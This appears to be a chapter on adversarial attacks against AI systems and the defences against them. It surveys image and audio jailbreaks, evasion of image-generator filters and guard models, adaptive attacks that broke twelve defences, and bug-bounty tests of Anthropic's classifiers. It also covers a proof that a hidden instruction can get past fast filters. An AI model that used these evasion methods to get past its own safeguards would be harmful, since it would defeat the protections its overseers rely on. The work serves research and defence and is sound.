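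The best text attack of the time succeeded in at most 8% of cases on Vicuna, the language model inside several of these systems. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this low rate could be due to weak attacks rather than effective safety training. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an older model, produce a certain rare token, then checked whether the automated methods could find any input with the same effect. The better method solved 11% of these tasks, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure to break a model was therefore weak evidence that the model was safe. They conjectured that a better text search would succeed against safety-trained models, and the GCG attack by Zou and colleagues soon supported this conjecture.

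Their test for success was crude, since any output containing the chosen phrase counted. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, had people inspect the answers, and they asked a harder question: whether one picture could unlock many different requests. They looked for

min over x of the sum of [ −log p(yᵢ | x) ]

where the yᵢ are 66 insulting sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general. The picture x makes these sentences more likely even without a request. The researchers then showed the model the same picture together with 40 harmful instructions and generated ten answers to each. The table gives the share of harmful answers from a 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4.

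| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Pixels changed by up to 16 of 255 steps | Any pixel values | Computed text instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group's identity | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The picture also worked for disinformation and crime, which the 66 sentences did not cover, so it seems to have moved the model towards harmful answers in general. However, MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it gave harmful answers to between a fifth and half of the requests without any attack. The researchers also attacked a version of LLaVA built on the better-protected Llama 2. On a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the attack raised its share of toxic answers from 9% to 52%.

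The text attack in the last column had the same objective and used about 12 times as much computation. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker has far more possible pictures to choose from than texts of equivalent length. In MiniGPT-4, a picture takes up the same space as 32 text tokens. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹²⁸ texts of that length, while the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. Qi and colleagues add that better methods for searching text might narrow the gap between the two attacks.

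Qi and colleagues also tried cleaning the pictures with DiffPure, which adds random noise and then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a natural picture. An attack with no limit on pixel values had raised MiniGPT-4's share of toxic answers from 35% to 66%, and cleaning brought it back to 31–34%. The smallest perturbation, which had raised the share to 54%, was harder to remove, and 38–50% of answers were still toxic after cleaning. They warn that an attacker who knows about the cleaning might design a perturbation that survives it.

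### Why these pictures rarely work on other models

The strongest results above needed the model's weights. Attackers don't have the weights of a closed product, so they need a picture computed on another model to work on it too. Qi and colleagues found some transfer of this kind among their three models. A picture computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic answers from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which is also built on Vicuna, but only from 9% to 18% on LLaVA with Llama 2. These are the best results from four versions of each attack, and they measure toxic text rather than useful answers to forbidden requests.

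Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, set a stricter test, requiring answers to be both harmful and helpful to the person asking. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 they trained for the study. An optimised image always jailbroke the model it targeted, usually for many kinds of request, but had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared the target's vision encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as attacking one.

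Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether this failure also occurs between almost identical models. In one test, they optimised a picture against one model and then tried it on versions that had started from the same weights but trained on additional data. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers for harmful helpfulness. The score was about 88% on the attacked model, and on the others it rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. In another test, they continued to train the attacked model. After three passes through the data instead of one, the picture had lost most of its effect, with a score of about 40% compared with 30% without an attack. They got strong transfer only by optimising a picture against eight models very similar to the target, and this method failed when the target had gone through an extra stage of training.

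An outsider rarely has access to eight models closely related to a commercial one. Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find transferable images despite serious efforts, but they do not claim that such images are impossible.

This result was puzzling, because perturbed pictures transfer between classifiers and some computed texts transfer between language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an attack can transfer if it changes the data that models share, but usually not if it changes a model's internal representation of the data. Two models may give the same answers while storing information in different ways.

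Suppose a network represents a photo of a cat by the numbers (3, 5), and its output is the first number, 3. A second network stores the same information in the opposite order, as (5, 3), and outputs the second number, also 3. The two networks give the same output for every photo, so any change to a photo affects both outputs equally. If an attacker instead adds (2, 0) to each network's internal numbers, the first network's output rises from 3 to 5, but the second's stays at 3 because its numbers become (7, 3).

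Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens if the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first. The average size of the effect, compared with the effect on the attacked network, is then about

√( 2 / (πH) )

where H is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. Real models are not random rotations of each other, so this is an illustration of the problem and not an estimate.

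In experiments, perturbed pixels transferred between image classifiers, but changes to the classifiers' internal values hardly did. Similarly, a sequence of 80 optimised embeddings could jailbreak one language model but had little effect on others. Computed text suffixes did transfer across a set of 16 vision-language models, with success rates on new models ranging from 0% to 100%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that, for the language model inside such a system, text is the shared data, while a picture arrives as a change to its internal values. They report that attacks through pictures can also transfer when two systems represent pictures similarly enough after the connecting network. This explanation fits the results well, but what counts as data or representation depends on the part of the system. Pixels are ordinary data for the vision encoder, so we expect perturbations that fool it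 about what a picture shows to transfer better than perturbations that have to override a language model's refusals.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report that slightly altered pictures led commercial models to describe a different scene in 60% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, GPT-6.1 Sol was also used to judge the answers, and another test in the paper gives 68% for Astra. Even the leading models of September 2026 can therefore misreport a picture that looks normal to a person. Such errors matter for agents that rely on screenshots and services that check photos, although mistaking a cat for a dog, for example, doesn't break any safety rule.

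The evidence for jailbreaks is weaker. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a method whose pictures work for many requests and on several models, but the commercial models tested were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and no longer new. The failures of 2024 are therefore not conclusive, but it is still unclear whether a picture computed on an open model can jailbreak a leading commercial one.

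### Sound

Sound is also continuous, since a recording is a long list of numbers that an attacker can shift slightly. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenAI's Whisper, an open model that transcribes speech. They computed a single 0.64-second sound that makes the model produce the token that ends its output. When they played it before speech samples, Whisper transcribed nothing for more than 97% of them. Geiping and colleagues achieved the same effect with text when they made LLaMA-2 stop before its first word.

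Someone could use such a sound to hide a recording from an automatic moderator, or to stop a voice assistant from responding to other people. The researchers had Whisper's weights and added the sound directly to the audio file. An attacker who plays it through a loudspeaker has to account for echoes and background noise, much as one who uses a printed patch has to account for lighting.

### Getting a picture past every filter

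Image generators usually take text as input, and the restricted output is a picture. A prompt filter first checks the words, and a text encoder turns them into numbers. The generator then produces a picture from these numbers and random noise, and an output filter inspects the picture. Some systems also compare the picture with the prompt.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, define a successful attack on the whole system as a solution to

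max over p of Sim( M(p, z), intent ), provided that h₁ = h₂ = … = 0

M(p, z) is the picture the generator makes from prompt p and noise z, and Sim measures how well it matches what the attacker originally wanted. Each h stands for one filter and equals 1 if that filter blocks the request and 0 if it doesn't. The formula extends the double constraint on attacks against a guarded generator to several filters. The user normally learns only that something was blocked, not which filter blocked it.

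A greeting-card company might forbid its image generator to draw cats. A customer who wants one could avoid the word and describe a small pet that purrs, which the prompt filter would let through. But the better the description works, the more clearly the picture shows a cat, and the more likely the output filter is to recognise it. A vaguer description is more likely to pass the output filter, partly because the generator may draw a different animal, such as a rabbit. Wen and colleagues cite this conflict to explain why beating several filters together is harder than beating each one separately.

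Adding a second filter makes evasion harder, but how much harder depends on whether the two filters miss the same requests. If a prompt filter and an output filter each miss 10% of disguised requests, and their errors are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they tend to miss the same requests, as many as 10% can.

The definition also simplifies by treating each filter's decision as fixed by the prompt. An output filter checks the picture, which changes with the noise even when the prompt stays the same. If a prompt gets past the output filter 5% of the time, a customer who generates 20 pictures has a 64% chance of receiving at least one.

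### Where each layer goes wrong

A prompt filter has the same weaknesses as other text filters, and the image generator's text encoder may capture a meaning the filter missed. If a customer types the word for "cat" in a language the filter doesn't cover, the encoder may still produce numbers close to those for "cat", and the generator draws a cat.

Developers can also try to remove a concept from the generator itself by fine-tuning it to no longer produce that concept. This is called *concept erasure*, and Wen and colleagues cite a method called ESD as an example. An erased generator would be safer than a filtered one if the ability were really gone, because no prompt could then produce the concept.

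Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They took generators from which other researchers had erased concepts and, without changing the weights, searched for a new embedding that would act like an invented word and bring a concept back. They recovered erased concepts from every method they examined. The fine-tuning had mostly broken the link between a concept's usual words and its picture, but the generator could still draw it. In that respect, erasure resembles the safety training of language models.

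The search requires access to the model's weights, and a customer of a commercial service can't submit an embedding. The experiment therefore shows that the generator can still produce the erased content, but not that an ordinary user could make it do so. Wen and colleagues also cite Ring-A-Bell, a method that exposes weaknesses in generators that have had concepts erased. Erasure can still reduce how often a generator produces such content by accident, which may be the more common problem for a service with honest customers.

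The output filter has the advantage that it judges the result and doesn't need to understand the prompt. Its quality depends on what its developers chose to look for. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, examined the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. The filter turns each picture into a list of numbers a and compares it with stored lists c₁, c₂ and so on, each of which represents a forbidden concept. It blocks the picture if

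cos(a, cₖ) > tₖ for any k

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and tₖ is the threshold for concept k. The developers had published the stored lists but not the words behind them. The researchers recovered the words by checking which likely candidates produced matching numbers. All 17 main concepts were sexual. The filter had no entry for violence or gore, so it let such pictures through without any attack.

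A comparison of this kind can also miss a concept it does cover, because the list summarises the whole picture. Suppose the card company's filter has a threshold of 0.20 for cats. A portrait of a cat might score 0.24 and be stopped, while a crowded kitchen with a cat in one corner might score 0.17. The developer could lower the threshold to 0.16, but the filter would then also block pictures of foxes and fur coats. Stable Diffusion's filter was mainly a protection against unwanted surprises, since the model runs on the user's own computer and anyone who can edit a few lines of code can switch the filter off.

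Companies that run a generator on their own servers can enforce their filters and combine several. OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 3, for example, describes protections both before and during generation. Wen and colleagues tested an automated attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4, its successor SDXL, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, and reported success rates of up to 99.63% against combined filters. That figure is the highest from several set-ups and applies to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. It shows that adding filters does not by itself make a system secure, but it is a poor guide to how well such attacks work on the commercial generators of 2026.

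### Perturbations that protect a photograph

The same fragility can also help protect people from having their photos manipulated. Anyone can download a holiday photo and ask an image generator to place the people in it somewhere embarrassing. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which adds a barely visible perturbation to a photo before its owner publishes it.

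Many editing tools first use an encoder E to compress the photo into a shorter list of numbers, and then work on that list. The simpler version of PhotoGuard looks for

min over d of the distance between E(x + d) and E(grey)

with the usual limit on the size of d. To a person, the protected photo x + d looks like the original x. To the editing tool, it resembles a plain grey picture, so the edited version has little to do with the people in the photo. A second version runs the whole editing process and adjusts the perturbation until the final picture is poor. This works better but takes much more memory and time, because the gradient has to pass through many steps of the generator.

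Here the photo's owner acts as the attacker, and the person misusing the photo defends a model against the owner's perturbation. The attacker usually has the advantage, but in this case the defender does, because the owner has to commit to a perturbation first and can't update copies that others have already made. Someone who wants to edit the photo can study the protection, try several ways to remove it, or wait for a new generator with a different encoder.

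These protective perturbations are easy to remove. Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) found in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* that they do not survive ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. Many websites compress uploaded photos automatically, so a photo might lose its protection before anybody tries to remove it. DiffPure, which Qi and colleagues used to clean malicious pictures, relies on a similar effect, so a tool that makes a chatbot safer can also strip the protection from a photo.

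Artists have used related tools, such as Glaze, to try to stop others from fine-tuning a generator to imitate their style. This is closer to poisoning than to evasion, because the perturbation has to spoil the training. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested several of these tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) and had people compare the imitations. Simple steps with existing software, such as enlarging the pictures with an upscaler, defeated all the tools. The researchers warn that such tools can give artists a false sense of security.

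Protection may still deter someone who tries a single edit with a standard tool and gives up. To make protection last, Salman and colleagues proposed that companies that develop generators provide the perturbations and ensure later models still respond to them. This would solve the problem of new encoders for companies that take part, but it would not bind someone who runs an open model at home.

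## Filters and training as defences, and how they fail

Some defences only check a request's text for signs of tampering, regardless of what the request means. They suit computed attacks, which often contain strings that no person would write.

### Signs of tampering

A *perplexity check* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it, then

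perplexity = exp( average of [ −log p ] )

If each token of an ordinary message has a probability of 1/20, the message has a perplexity of 20. Gibberish whose tokens each have a probability of 1/5,000 has a perplexity of 5,000, so a developer can set a threshold between the two and block anything above it.

But averaging over a whole message can hide a short string. If 20 of these odd tokens appear in a message of 1,000, its perplexity rises only from 20 to about 22. The developer therefore has to check short passages separately, which also flags more product codes, unusual names and phrases in rare languages. An attacker who knows about the check can make the search favour fluent text, and a jailbreak already written in ordinary language passes without this change.

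*Randomised smoothing* relies on the fact that computed attack strings tend to fail when a few characters change. The application makes several copies of a request, changes some characters in each at random, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority result. If an attack string still works in 20% of altered copies, it has a 0.6% chance of working in at least six out of ten. The defence is much weaker against a persuasive pretext, such as a story about an English teacher, because a few misspellings don't change the story. If the pretext works in 90% of copies, it has a 99.8% chance of working in at least six out of ten. Using ten copies also makes the model do ten times the work.

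The vote is essential because random misspellings sometimes turn a refusal into an answer, as Hughes and colleagues showed. For image classifiers, this kind of averaging can provide a certified defence, but the proof holds only for changes of limited size, and there is no comparable way to measure the size of a pretext.

### Training on attacks

The version of adversarial training that worked best on image classifiers computes new attacks against the current weights at every training step. Searching for an attack string against a language model takes so many evaluations that many developers instead compute or collect a set of attacks once and train on that. According to Nasr and colleagues, experience with image classifiers shows that training on a fixed set fails against attackers who adapt. Even computing new attacks at every step gave meaningful protection only against the kinds of attack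 used in training.

*Circuit breakers*, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, act on a model's activations rather than its choice of words. The developer trains the model to change its usual activations on harmful text while keeping those on harmless text the same. If an attack gets the model to start a harmful answer, the answer should then break down into nonsense. In principle, this doesn't depend on how the attacker words the request, because every successful attack has to produce harmful text. It could also help with shallow refusals, since it can take effect in the middle of an answer. But the training uses particular examples of harmful text, and an attacker can look for a way to get the same content without triggering the change in activations.

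### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers and 11 other defences in October 2025. They chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed against each defence, drawing on four kinds: gradient search, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human effort. The table gives the highest success rate they reported for automated attacks in the main test of each defence.

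| Defence | How it works | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a computed protective text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts activations that lead to harmful text | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 100% |
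| MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | 96% |
| Protect AI | Checks the input with a small classifier | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Checks the input with a small classifier | 94% |
| PIGuard | Checks the input with a small classifier | 71% |
| Model Armor | Checks the input with Google's own detector | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input makes a second model drop a secret word | Over 80% |
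| MELON | Runs the agent again on a different task and compares its actions | 95% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on a task the attacker substituted for the user's. The MELON result assumes an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, the search still succeeded 76% of the time.

In the original tests of most of these defences, attackers' success rates were near zero. Much of the difference arises because those tests used fixed sets of old attacks. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through only 2% of the attacks in a standard collection. That collection's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A useless filter added to GPT-5 Mini would therefore have appeared to give perfect protection when tested with the standard attack.

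Two results are more favourable to the defences. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search would overcome these defences, but they did not run one. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 74% to 39% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Protect AI's detector had the same effect. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks, but it did little to stop the search.

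In the human part of the test, more than 500 participants competed on 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes. As a group they beat the automated search, which succeeded on 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted. Only three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. People therefore outperformed the search in this test largely because there were so many of them.

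Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defence secure if it fails after a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors. Their automated search also had advantages that a real product might deny an attacker, such as access to a detector's confidence scores. The results therefore don't show how difficult or expensive an attack would be for an ordinary criminal, or how many casual attempts a defence would stop. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

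They left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's plan before it receives untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios. They also did not test the largest filters that AI companies use, which need far more computation than the small classifiers in the table.

### Guard models and simple tricks

Small classifiers of this kind, often called guard models, are popular because a developer can put one in front of any chatbot without changing the chatbot. An attacker may not need a long search to get past them. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six guard systems on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, using 12 methods of altering the characters, such as adding accents, look-alike letters or invisible symbols. The table shows how often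 each guard labelled the altered attacks as harmless, averaged over the 12 methods.

| Guard | Prompt injections | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88% | 92% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 51% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 60% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 73% |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | Not tested | 73% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | Not tested |

The most effective method evaded detection every time. The least effective, which deleted letters at random, worked on 27% of the injections and 8% of the jailbreaks.

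The researchers also tried eight established methods that find the words that most influence a classifier's decision and replace or misspell them. These methods were less successful overall, but they changed the ranking of the guards. On prompt injections, Meta's guard failed only 3% of the time, while the second version of Protect AI's guard failed 68% of the time. Meta's guard was weak against altered characters but strong against altered words, and Protect AI's second version was the opposite, so a single robustness score would hide how they differ.

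Some attacks on Microsoft's guard, which reveals only its decision, worked better when the researchers used Protect AI's public model to find the important words. One method's success on prompt injections rose from 63% to 72%. Most other methods gained less, and one did slightly worse.

In all these tests, an attack counted as successful if the guard labelled a malicious prompt as harmless. An attack on a guarded model must also work on the chatbot, which might still have refused the request or failed to understand it. Deleting letters or turning text upside down can make a prompt harder for the chatbot to interpret too. The results show how easily these guards misclassify altered text, but not how often an attacker would get a harmful answer.

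### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic built a much larger system to stop universal jailbreaks, which are particularly dangerous because they let someone without expertise get answers to one forbidden question after another. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are language models trained to check a chatbot's input and output.

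The researchers generate the training data from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and restricted content. A company that wanted to ban football from its office chatbot, for example, might restrict "discussing match results" and permit "organising the company sports day". A language model without safety training then writes many requests in each category, along with answers to them. The researchers can label each example by the category they asked for.

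Software then translates and rephrases the examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, keeping the same labels. A language model generates new attacks as further examples, and harmless requests from contractors help limit false alarms. The rules about permitted content also help limit false alarms, since a filter trained only on restricted examples might learn to block the whole subject. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data.

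Users expect to read an answer as the chatbot writes it, so the output classifier has to work before the answer is complete. After every token, it estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the software stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever has appeared on the screen, so the classifier has to detect harm early.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 people, an estimated 183 of whom took part actively, and set ten forbidden questions. The testers spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six across all their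 reports.

The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading. Testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or produced very long answers that earned points because of their length. A software error caused the apparent universal jailbreak in another report by displaying up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered a stop.

On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The filters therefore reduced harmful answers far more than safety training did. The 16% starting figure is probably low because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions so much to get past the filters.

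The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation, with a wider range of permitted content and a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks that differed from the training data, it reduced the attackers' success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The system also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

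These favourable figures come from two different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused nearly half of all traffic, while the usable version faced only automated attacks in the study. In a later seven-day test, participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the system. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight of the test's questions, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

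### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of the first system. Attackers spread a request across a long text in pieces that looked harmless separately, or made the chatbot answer in code words. For example, if an office chatbot is not allowed to discuss football, an employee might agree with it to call football "gardening". A classifier that checks only the output then receives a harmless text about gardening.

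Such tricks also make the chatbot less capable. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two results worried the researchers, because a future attack might reduce the model's capability even less.

They replaced the two separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the answer together with the request, so it also checks the agreement about gardening. It found more attacks but needed 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they then used two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one, which makes the final decision. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its alarms don't cause refusals.

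The final version uses a *linear probe* as its first stage. For each token, the chatbot has already computed its activations a, and the probe turns them into a probability of harm:

P(harm) = σ(w·a + b)

Training sets the weights w and the number b, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. On a typical open model, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. A probe's score can jump at a single odd word, so the researchers average it over neighbouring tokens. About 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. This combination works better than two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

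Testers again tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, an attack is serious if it got at least half of the full detail on more than five questions. Computation is shown relative to the first generation.

| System | Computing cost | Serious attacks per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
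| Two stages | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the improvement in security is less certain because serious attacks were so rare. Testers found one serious attack in about 198,000 attempts on the final version, over an estimated 1,736 hours. If the final version were no better than the first generation, we would expect them to find 3.7, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. That calculation treats attempts as independent, although a tester's attempts build on one another. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

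No tester found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system or the final version. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme broke the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A test with prizes therefore measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and more specialised attackers may do better.

OpenAI's safeguards are also layered, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the company's own descriptions. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute checks it for harm. Anthropic's first stage looks for harm directly. OpenAI's first stage has an easier task, but it must send harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, to the second stage too.

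### Rare attacks among ordinary requests

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones. Just under 2% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

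In general, the share of flagged requests that are harmful is

πc / ( πc + (1 − π)f )

where π is the share of all requests that are harmful, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it flags by mistake. When π is tiny, f matters much more than c. Raising c from 99% to 100% would add one correct alarm in this example. Reducing f from 0.5% to 0.05% would remove about 4,500 false ones, and about 17% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

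The final version of Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in total, or about 500 requests per million. Nobody knows how many harmful requests that traffic contained, so it's impossible to tell from this figure how many were flagged correctly.

Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on what the company does after an alarm. If the chatbot only refuses to answer, 5,000 people per million requests are wrongly refused and can rephrase their question. If the company closes an account after a single alarm, it will be wrong about 98% of the time. If employees review every alarm, they will read about 50 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and may start to overlook the harmful ones.

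Tracking a filter's alarms by account makes them more informative, because an attacker usually needs many attempts. Suppose the filter flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and an honest user sends 200 a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more alarms in a day is about one in 6,500. Someone searching for a way past the filter may trigger hundreds. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully automated search that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, but the search triggered a very large number of flags, on accounts that were exempt from bans.

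A filter's errors are often correlated, so the same legitimate user, such as a chemistry teacher, may trigger several false alarms every day. A company that bans accounts after a fixed number of alarms would lose some of these users in the subjects it watches most closely. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, so the company has to look for similar requests across accounts. An attacker who develops an attack on a substitute model may leave no series of failed attempts for the company to detect.

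### A proof about fast filters

Better training could improve all these filters, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no fast prompt filter can ever be good enough. Their main theorem is that, for any source of varied, harmless prompts, some attacker can make some language model produce harmful output using prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones.

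The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. Such a puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a certain amount of computation, which extra computers can't speed up. In one well-known construction, the puzzle's creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time.

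If the primes are 5 and 11, n is 55. With r as 3 and t as 10, the ten squarings give 9, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31 and 26. Someone who knows the primes can instead divide 2¹⁰ by 4 × 10, which leaves a remainder of 24, and then compute the remainder of 3²⁴ divided by 55. The result is also 26, but it takes only five multiplications. With enormous primes and billions of squarings, the puzzle's author can still calculate the answer quickly, while everyone else has to do every squaring.

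The attacker uses the answer to a puzzle as a key to encrypt an instruction, such as to write that cats are dogs. The encrypted instruction looks like random bits. A language model normally uses random bits to choose its tokens, so the attacker substitutes the encrypted ones and has the model write a prompt that reads like any other harmless prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that must run much faster can't solve the puzzle in time.

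The researchers built this target model for the proof and call it contrived. No ordinary chatbot behaves like it, so the theorem doesn't show that a filter for any particular chatbot must fail. The researchers argue, however, that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks exploiting a similar gap in resources worked on deployed chatbots, though without a formal link to the proof. It also reports that a reasoning model used as a filter caught all of these attacks but took 70 times as long as fast classifiers.

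The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model it guards, because that filter could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues consider such filters impractical, since a company could use a trustworthy filter of that strength in place of the model, and an untrustworthy one would itself need checking. A company might still pay to run a second large model just to check requests. It could not save money by sending that model only the prompts a fast filter flags, because the fast filter would miss the hidden instruction.

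Three further theorems cover stronger filters, but under special conditions. In two of them, the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one, so the attacker can send encrypted instructions that no feasible filter can recognise. This could describe a model with a deliberate backdoor, but not a normal chatbot. The third theorem covers output filters, including ones more powerful than the model. In this case, the harm is hidden in a puzzle inside the answer, and neither the filter nor the model can detect that the answer will cause harm. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise in an answer.

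They conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety and that judgment has to be part of the model itself. A linear probe falls between an external filter and the model's own judgment. It is a filter, but it uses the activations of the model it guards, so if the model decrypts a hidden instruction, the probe has access to the result without decrypting it separately. The theorems assume a filter without that access, so they don't rule out that a probe could recognise the instruction, though they don't show that it would.

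## How the strength of safeguards is measured

OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, found a jailbreak that worked on many cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives three success rates for this attack. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a test called CyberGym. The rate was 10.0% with the safeguards running, and zero after OpenAI had adapted them to the attack. Although all three figures are correct, someone who knew only one of them could badly misjudge the model.

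### One model, many success rates

The three rates differ because the attack faced different obstacles. Developers often test a model on its own to measure the effect of its training, while outsiders usually attack the finished product, which includes filters. Testers may also see more than a customer would. For example, OpenAI showed outside testers its classifiers' labels and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations.

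The measured strength of a safeguard also depends on which requests are used to test it. Suppose a chatbot must not help people annoy their flatmates, so it should refuse to explain how to bring a cat into a flat to make an allergic flatmate sneeze. If an attacker asks only how to bring a cat into a flat, the chatbot answers and the tester records a successful attack, although no safeguard has failed.

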